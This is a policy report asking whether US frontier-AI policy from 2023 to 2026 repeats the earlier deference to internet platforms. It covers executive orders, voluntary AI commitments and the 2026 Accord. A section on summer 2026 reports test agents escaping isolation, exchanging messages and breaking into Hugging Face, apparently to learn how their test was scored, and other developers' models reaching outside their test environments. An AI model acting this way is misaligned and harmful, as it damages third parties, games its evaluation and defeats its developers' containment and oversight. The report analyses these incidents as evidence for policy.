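# Does US policy on frontier AI repeat the deference once shown to internet platforms?

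## What was US deference to platforms, and how would we recognise it again?

Between about 2005 and 2016, Google, Facebook, Twitter and similar internet platforms grew from young companies into the main places where Americans searched, talked and read the news. The federal government wrote few rules for them. The companies decided for themselves what data to collect, what to show and what to remove, and officials mostly intervened afterwards, if at all.

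Since 2023 the US government has faced a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These come from a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the technology columnist Casey Newton warned them about the precedent. According to the summary of his column in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the debate over social media after 2016 never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation, which left the job mainly to judges and juries.

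The comparison is easier to make than to check, because "the government left them alone" can describe several quite different things.

### What deference means

Regulatory deference is a government's choice to let an industry decide how to conduct itself, even though the government has, or could obtain, the power to set rules. (Lawyers also use "deference" to describe a court accepting an agency's reading of a statute, which is a separate subject.) Two other situations also leave an industry with few rules, but neither is deference.

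One is inability. An agency cannot fine a company for conduct that no law forbids, and a president cannot set up a general licensing system that no statute authorises. If a president lacks the power to require testing, we can infer little about what he wanted from the fact that he made it voluntary. But inability does not fully explain the order President Trump signed in June 2026, which asked AI companies to submit their strongest models for voluntary testing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, says that any regulations would have to come from Congress. That is too strong, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used existing export law to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* recounts. The order itself, the White House's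 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also contains a clause against reading its testing section as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. By including that clause, Trump turned down a power in advance, which looks much more like choice than inability.

A government may also decline to regulate because it has studied a risk and concluded that existing law covers it or that the harm is small. In that case officials have used their own judgement instead of the industry's. The evidence for such a decision is a record showing that somebody examined the conduct, gave reasons, and ideally said what would change the answer. Trump's AI order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) is a borderline case. He told officials to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's earlier AI order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or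 rescind, where the law allowed, whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance". The order therefore required a review, but the test was whether a measure obstructed that policy, and officials could apply it without asking whether the danger behind the measure was real. A defender would answer that the administration had already weighed the drawbacks of early regulation and found them too great. That may be right, but the order does not set out that reasoning.

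It seems fair to say that the government "could obtain" a power when the people who would have to agree have not seriously tried to grant it, or when leaders who could have forced a vote chose not to. Congress could in principle pass almost any law about AI, so on a looser reading the government would be deferring to every industry it has not regulated. In practice, a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and a president willing to sign it. If Congress passes a bill and the president vetoes it, Congress has not deferred, though the president may have.

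Nothing in the definition makes deference a mistake. Whether restraint towards the platforms was wise is a separate question from whether it happened.

### The platform-era record

The platforms began with a lot of goodwill. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, which Michael Frank wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Politicians of both parties saw the companies as innovators and job creators, and few had much to gain from confronting them.

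Congress passed no general privacy statute, even after the Obama White House proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" in 2012 and asked for legislation. Older laws covered particular kinds of data, such as health records and information about children, but none governed what a search engine or a social network could collect from adults.

The companies also had broad legal immunity. Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. Congress wrote it before most of the platforms existed and left its core in place as they grew. Software makers more generally were also protected, though less by statute. Frank describes how licence agreements, private contracts and out-of-court settlements took the place of settled law on software liability. He quotes two legal scholars, Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig,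 who had found no court willing to treat a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

Merger review was light. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, let Google buy the advertising firm DoubleClick in 2007 and let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It is hard to tell whether the FTC was deferring to the platforms or was unable to stop them. The agencies had ample power on paper, since the Clayton Act requires them to prove only that a merger *may* substantially lessen competition. But as Frank points out, enforcers had learned to argue in terms of higher prices, reduced output and less innovation, and a free service has no price to raise. When the FTC did challenge Meta's acquisition of the virtual-reality firm Within, it lost in court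 in 2023, which suggests that earlier challenges might have failed too. The loss does not explain why the agency left the Instagram and WhatsApp deals alone at the time, however, and on balance the merger record looks like deference, although the agency also faced a real legal obstacle.

Finally, officials relied on companies' promises. In January 2013 the FTC closed its investigation of Google's search business after Google promised in a letter, without a formal order, to change some of its practices. Promises of this sort can attract many signatories but achieve little in practice. Frank gives the example of a federal programme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. A significant number of businesses joined, but an inspector general reported in 2020 that few of them had shared anything useful.

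This report ends the platform era in 2016 because the parties then split over how platforms should handle speech. Democrats wanted to narrow Section 230 so that platforms would remove more harmful material. Republicans, most of whom believed that the platforms favoured liberal views, wanted to change it so that platforms would remove less. Congress still passed little, but by then it was deadlocked, so only its inaction in the earlier years, when it was content to leave platforms alone, is good evidence of deference.

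### Six tests

Officials seldom describe their own policy as deference. Six questions help to identify it from what they do.

1. *Are there binding duties before a product is released?* Facebook could redesign its news feed without telling anyone in government, whereas a drug company must win approval before it sells a drug. Between those poles lie weaker duties, to report or to test, and it matters which of them a rule imposes. A voluntary scheme does not count as a duty, however many companies join it. The exception is a scheme that companies dare not refuse. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* raises that doubt about the June 2026 framework, given the pressure that the government had already put on Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon.

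2. *Do agencies use the powers they already have?* This is the most telling of the six, because it removes the excuse of inability. An agency that holds a usable power and leaves it idle has made a choice. Old statutes often stretch further than people expect: Biden based his reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950.

3. *Who pays for harm?* If a statute, a contract or an unhelpful precedent stops injured people from recovering their losses, they are in effect subsidising the product. The law may also push the blame onto someone else. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, the first such death in the United States, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company, Frank notes, although the software had failed to classify the victim as a pedestrian crossing the street.

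4. *How much room do the states have?* Federal inaction means one thing when states remain free to legislate and another when Washington also tries to stop them. The tool for stopping them is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It comes in a strong form, which clears away all state rules on a subject, and in a milder one, "floor preemption", which displaces only those weaker than the federal standard. A government that writes no rules itself and preempts everyone else's has gone past leaving the industry alone and is protecting it from regulation.

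5. *Who supplies the expertise and writes the standards?* Binding rules can still defer to industry if only the industry knows enough to fill them in. The June 2026 order points both ways. The director of the National Security Agency decides, by a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which models count as "covered frontier models", but officials design the testing framework together with the developers.

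6. *Do officials invoke national rivalry to loosen control or to tighten it?* The same rival can serve either purpose. In May 2026 Trump put off signing the testing order because he feared that it would cost American companies their lead over China. In June his Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds, at a time of growing concern, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that the Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse advanced models. An appeal to China therefore proves nothing until one sees what the official did next.

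The answers will not all agree, and adding them into a score would be a mistake. A government might impose no duties on companies before release and still pursue them hard after something goes wrong. That would be a different approach to regulation, but not necessarily a deferential one.

### Whose policy is it?

"US policy" is shorthand for the actions of the White House, Congress, federal agencies, the courts and fifty states, which often conflict. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports both events.

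The split does not always follow party lines. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate. Fiefia then unseated a senator from his own party with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Anyone who claims that "the United States" deferred to AI developers in early 2026 has to specify whether that includes Utah's legislators.

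### Federal AI policy in four phases

*Reporting duties, October 2023 to January 2025.* On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). He told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until Commerce defined the technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. These provisions did not require developers to wait for the government's permission.

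From January 2025 to mid-2026, the Trump administration pursued deregulation. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note to the US Code on Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed the order on AI dominance, which required a review of all actions taken under Biden's order. In his December 2025 order against state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these federal moves against state law was itself a statute.

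*Voluntary testing alongside ad hoc controls, from mid-2026.* In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security holes in software. The news alarmed officials, and on 2 June Trump signed the testing order. If the developer agrees, the order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made testing agreements in 2024 with the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since joined them.

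In a single summer, the administration ran a voluntary scheme and also took two commercial models offline. Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the export-control order of 12 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI held back the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

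Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto from Trump, who remains president until January 2029. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, the executive branch has largely driven federal AI policy for the past two years. A president can revoke an executive order with another one, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, whereas the platforms could rely for two decades on an immunity that Congress had written into law.

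The incoming Democratic majority in the House has so far mostly made requests. Its committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. They will not have the subpoena power to compel those reports until January 2027.

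## How alike are the arguments for leaving the industry alone?

The argument for leaving internet platforms alone predates Google and Facebook. On 1 July 1997, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out how the federal government planned to treat business on the internet. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who directed the 18 agencies behind it, called it a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

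The Framework has five principles. Private companies should lead, and governments should avoid "undue restrictions" on online trade. Where governments have to act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". They should accept that rules written for telephones and broadcasting may not suit the internet, and they should keep the law consistent across borders. Clinton directed the heads of departments and agencies to let these principles guide their work on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The approach continued after he left office. When the Obama White House asked for privacy legislation in 2012, it still wanted companies and advocacy groups to write the detailed codes of conduct.

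Clinton's officials argued that needless regulation would reduce the supply of online products and raise their price, and that technology was moving so fast that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". On electronic money, they thought it was too early to write sensible policy and preferred to watch individual experiments. Together these reasons make up the innovation-first framing, the argument that rules should wait because regulating early does more harm by holding back innovation than it prevents.

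### The same claims, 28 years later

Parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 make the same claims as the 1997 Framework, in similar words. Clinton's officials wrote that for electronic commerce "to flourish", "the private sector must continue to lead". Trump's officials wanted the government to create conditions where "private-sector-led innovation can flourish" (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, a copy from an archive of AI policy documents). The Framework calls for a review of laws that might hinder online trade, so that agencies could revise or eliminate them. The Action Plan tells agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Both also urge patience because the technology is new. The Framework describes electronic payments as being at an "early stage", and the Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at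 this early stage". The similar wording probably owes more to the stock vocabulary of American deregulation than to copying.

Trump had set this direction in his first week. His two-page order of January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked policies that he described as "barriers to American AI innovation". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing" it. The White House used the same verb that December for Biden's policy, although Biden had required developers to report on their work, not to stop it. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance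 Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to try out a new technology without first getting official approval.

The arguments are more alike in their wording than in their circumstances. In 1997 officials predicted that internet commerce might reach "tens of billions of dollars" by the turn of the century. Vance cited an estimate that AI spending would reach about $700 billion in 2028, with over half of it in the United States. An industry that spends this much can afford compliance staff. Vance said he did not want to "snuff out the startups and the grad students", but a rule can exempt them. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a threshold of computing power that no graduate student would have reached. The stronger version of the "too early" argument is that officials do not yet know what to forbid,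 which holds whatever the size of the companies.

Vance also had a track record to cite. In 1997 Clinton's officials could only predict that restraint would produce growth, whereas in 2025 Vance could say that American leadership in AI was "no accident" and credit an "open regulatory environment". That explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to establish from one country's history, because the United States also had deep capital markets, a huge domestic market and the "world-class research institutions" that Trump's January order lists alongside free markets. The success of American companies is also evidence only of the benefits of restraint, so someone who thinks that the platforms seriously damaged privacy can still accept everything Vance said about growth.

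A more important difference is how well officials thought the companies understood their own technology. Clinton's officials doubted that they could keep up with the internet themselves, and assumed that the companies running it could. Trump's officials admitted in the Action Plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. If developers do not fully understand their products either, the usual reason for trusting them to judge the risks is weaker. The officials proposed a research programme on explaining and controlling AI systems at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws. They did not propose requiring developers to understand a model before releasing it. They wrote that whether and how to release open-weight models, which anyone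 can download and modify, is "fundamentally up to the developer".

In one respect Trump's officials trusted the industry less than Clinton's had. In 1997 officials treated companies and trade associations as partners, and left offensive content to filters and competing ratings systems. Vance, however, warned against "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts", and said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whom the regulation would benefit. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Developers that don't want federal contracts can ignore this condition, but officials would still have to judge a model's output to apply it. This suspicion of the industry comes from the dispute over platform speech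 after 2016, and the Framework contains nothing like it.

### What Clinton's officials promised to reconsider

The Framework was more conditional than its reputation suggests. The White House wrote that if private efforts could not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy". The Framework urged industry to deal promptly with the collection of information from children and warned that the government might otherwise act. It also accepted a government role in ensuring that online sellers described their goods fairly and that buyers had some redress.

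These warnings had mixed results. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. In 2000 a divided FTC concluded that self-regulation was not protecting adults' privacy well enough either and asked Congress for a law, but Congress never passed one. So several years before the platform era began, the agency best placed to judge considered the condition met, yet the policy did not change.

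Trump attached no comparable condition in January 2025, and the review he ordered did not cover whether developers were governing themselves well. His officials left slightly more room in the Action Plan. They recommended that regulators, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when applying existing law to AI, and that Washington not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The second recommendation fits awkwardly with the federal drive against state laws that followed. But they named no industry failure that would lead them to change course. On the text alone, this is a purer form of deference than the 1997 version, although Clinton's example suggests that we should not put too much weight on a promise to reconsider.

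### What else is in the Action Plan

Axios (2025) summed up the Action Plan as a green light for industry "to move as rapidly as it wants". That fairly describes the opening pages but not the whole document. Those pages also direct officials to review the FTC's past investigations and orders for anything that "unduly" burdens AI innovation.

Under the Plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is to examine frontier systems for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Plan's reason is that American models are ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. That is a good argument for testing, and it doesn't depend on the innovation-first framing. But CAISI is to test the systems "in partnership with" their developers, and the Plan includes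 no penalty for a developer that declines.

The Plan's toughest language is about biology. Institutions that receive federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The Plan calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which almost contradicts the Framework. Officials evidently understood that voluntary schemes are weak and were willing to say so. But the duty would fall on research institutions and, through them, their suppliers, not on the companies whose models might help someone design a pathogen.

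The Plan proposes new export controls on components of chipmaking machinery, location-checking features to find out whether advanced chips have ended up in forbidden countries, and possible tariffs on allies that sell what the United States withholds. Officials also wanted faster environmental permits for data centres, federal land to build them on and a larger electricity grid. They wanted to help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. With these measures the government is helping the industry to build and sell, rather than leaving it alone.

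The national security exception also has a precedent in 1997. The government then restricted exports of strong encryption, and Clinton's officials were encouraging "key recovery", which would let someone other than the user recover encrypted data. They boasted of having "liberalized" the export rules while protecting national security. When officials saw a threat from abroad, they were therefore already making exceptions to the principle that the private sector should lead. But Clinton's officials were loosening export controls, while the Action Plan calls for tighter ones.

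The Plan's measures look less mixed when sorted by who would bear them than when listed by topic. Research institutions, chip companies and foreign buyers would face new restrictions, but a frontier developer selling a model to the American public would face none before release.

### From Europe to China

The foreign problem that the Framework addressed was mainly Europe. A European Union directive barred the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. American negotiators set out to make the European test "sufficiently flexible to accommodate our approach", and they largely succeeded. The Safe Harbor agreement of 2000 let American companies certify their own compliance. It lasted until the EU's highest court struck it down in October 2015, near the end of the platform era.

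Clinton also promoted the approach abroad. At the launch he said he would seek a worldwide ban on "unnecessary regulations and cumbersome bureaucracies" that would hold back online trade, as RFE/RL (1997) reported. The following year Japan endorsed letting the private sector lead and avoiding unnecessary restrictions in a joint statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998). That November a similar statement with Australia, also in the Public Papers of the Presidents, called for a "light touch" where regulation was necessary. The underlying assumption was that every country would gain from open online trade.

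Obama defended the platforms more bluntly. In a February 2015 interview with the technology site Recode, he suggested that European scrutiny of Google and Facebook was sometimes commercially driven, because European companies could not compete with them. When American officials discussed China and the internet in those years, they mostly focused on censorship. China had blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010.

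At first the companies had little reason to argue that regulating them would help China. Washington was not threatening them with much regulation, and Facebook still hoped to enter the Chinese market. This changed once they were in political trouble. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The platforms took up the China argument to defend themselves after officials had begun to defer to them less, so it cannot be why officials deferred to them in the first place.

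Rivalry with China became an argument in US policy on frontier AI before ChatGPT was released, and it was used partly to justify government controls. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in 2021, presented AI as a contest with China and recommended both large public investment and tighter limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

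Trump and Vance used foreign rivalry to argue for deregulation, though they didn't always name the rival. The January 2025 order mentions no other country. In Paris, Vance spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of cheap 5G equipment exported by "authoritarian regimes", an obvious reference to China, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He also returned to an older dispute, attacking the EU's privacy and online-content laws and saying that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Action Plan is more direct about the rivalry. Its introduction, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and later passages compare American electricity supply unfavourably with China's and propose testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking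 points.

If the objection to regulation is that it slows growth, a critic can reply that preventing the harm matters more. But if regulation would mean losing a race on which national security depends, an official can concede the harm and still refuse to act. This second argument works only if the rule would slow American developers appreciably and the rival could use the time. A licensing system that held every model back for a year might meet both conditions, but a duty to send the government test results that a company has already produced almost certainly would not.

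### Do officials act on the China argument?

Officials' statements about AI do not reliably predict what they do. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports published by state AI committees and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks. Yet the states had passed more than 130 AI laws by 2024.

The best federal test of the China argument is the 2026 order on voluntary testing, which Trump postponed in May, citing the US lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that prominent technology figures had lobbied against the draft overnight, including Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The order Trump signed in June was nearly identical, except that it gave the government a shorter period of early access. Both versions were voluntary, so neither required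 companies to wait at all. This weakens the defense someone could offer that the shorter period removed the danger because two months matter in a fast-moving field. Lobbying seems to explain the May postponement at least as well as concern about China does.

Those who took the deregulatory language most seriously disliked the outcome. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised the Paris speech, described a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" in the order and feared that officials would use it to extend their control over AI development. Later in June, the export controls on Anthropic's models directly burdened an American developer.

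Officials have been less consistent about chips. The Action Plan describes denying computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". About a week before the plan was published, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. The administration argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

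## Do the White House's voluntary AI commitments repeat platform self-regulation?

The Clinton and Obama White Houses both wanted industry to write its own codes of conduct for the internet. Online advertisers, who funded most of the platforms' free services, wrote the most developed code.

### The advertising code

In February 2009 FTC staff suggested principles for behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads for people based on what they have done on other websites. That July the main advertising trade associations published their own code. Companies that followed it would tell people about the tracking, let them opt out, and ask for consent before using some sensitive data, such as medical records. From 2010 advertisers put a small blue triangular icon in the corner of targeted ads, which people could click to find an opt-out page. The associations set up the Digital Advertising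 Alliance (DAA) to run the programme.

The industry wrote the rules, starting from the FTC's outline, and also paid for the compliance checks. The Council of Better Business Bureaus, which businesses fund, investigated companies, published its decisions, and could refer uncooperative companies to the FTC. This enforcement got some companies to fix broken opt-outs.

The problem was the rules it enforced. Opting out stopped companies from using someone's browsing to target ads, but they could still collect the data for other purposes. The opt-out was usually stored in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-out. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University watched 45 people try nine tools for limiting such ads, including opt-out pages, and found serious usability problems with all nine. The icon is still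 in use, but it did little to change how much data companies collected.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was meant to be simpler. A person would change one setting, and their browser would send every website a request not to track them. FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010, and browser makers began adding the setting in 2011. But websites could ignore the request, so the setting worked only if companies agreed to comply.

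In February 2012, on the day the Obama White House published its privacy blueprint, the Digital Advertising Alliance promised that its members would honour a "Do Not Track" browser setting, and expected to have this working within nine months. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates had to agree on the details in a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web.

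Advocates and advertisers could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Advocates wanted to limit data collection, while advertisers wanted to limit only some uses of the data. They also disagreed about who could turn the setting on. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the request by default, and advertisers replied that they need not honour a default the user had not chosen. The DAA left the group in September 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the setting in 2014. The consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use it to help tell users apart.

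The advertisers' objection about defaults had some merit, but nobody in the process had the power to settle it either way. Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced bills in 2011 and 2013 that would have created that power, but neither reached a vote, so the advertisers lost little by walking out. California later passed a privacy law requiring businesses to honour a very similar browser signal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly over its failure to do so.

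### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Their other commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society such as bias, and build systems that address large problems such as climate change and cancer.

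The text signed in July covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then released, so it added no commitments for products already on sale. The September version covered models more powerful than the best each signatory had produced. Companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

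Officials were more involved in shaping the White House's AI commitments than the FTC was in shaping the advertising code, but the commitments had weaker provisions for checking compliance. The advertisers had at least paid someone to investigate complaints and publish the results, whereas the White House created no way to monitor AI companies or tell the public what they had done.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, an outside assessment by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The team looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters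 of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The earlier group had slightly longer to publish, but both had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories were companies whose practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the pledge mostly described what those companies were already doing.

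Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and no other scored above two-thirds.

### What the scores can show

A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Several of the eleven companies did little model development of their own, so this commitment hardly applied to them.

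High scores could also mislead. The commitment on marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, but half the companies met most of it by default because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any reasonable step because the White House had never said what would count as enough.

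The scores also don't measure what the pledge changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the Commerce Department's testing body. This pattern is consistent with companies keeping the promises that suited them, though a study without a comparison group cannot prove it. The platform-era code had the same problem, because an advertiser could display the icon on every ad and still collect as much data as before.

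### The summer of 2026

In 2023 the companies promised to test whether their models could help with hacking or take control of other systems, but three years later some of those tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to check for.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought those 700 were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company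 did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Other developers had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of these incidents had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached outside its test environment.

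OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the highest scores for 2024, appear most often in this list. Their openness may partly explain this, since a company that publishes more will tend to score better and have more known incidents. But their frequent appearance also shows that a good disclosure score is little evidence of whether a company can contain its own models.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

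On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

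The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
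3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

The wording about hacking suggests that the summer's incidents prompted the commitments, and Mascellino connects the two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed this kind of failure in the previous three months.

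The Accord is mostly about checking compliance, whereas the 2023 commitments named things to do, such as marking synthetic images, without saying how anyone would check. The Accord's four layers contain no promise to mark synthetic content or to report to the public. An external auditor is an advance on 2023, when each company was the only judge of its own compliance. This arrangement also resembles the advertising code, in which the industry paid an outside body to check compliance.

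In some ways, however, the advertisers' arrangement was stricter. A single body checked every company against the same code, published its findings and could turn to the FTC. Under the Accord, each developer picks its own auditor, and as National Law Review points out, no one is required to publish the audits. The Accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also does not specify how an auditor should test a model or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

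The Accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap and gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards for assessors, but the example is fair. A developer could also give its auditor such a narrow task that a favourable report would provide little information about the model's main risks.

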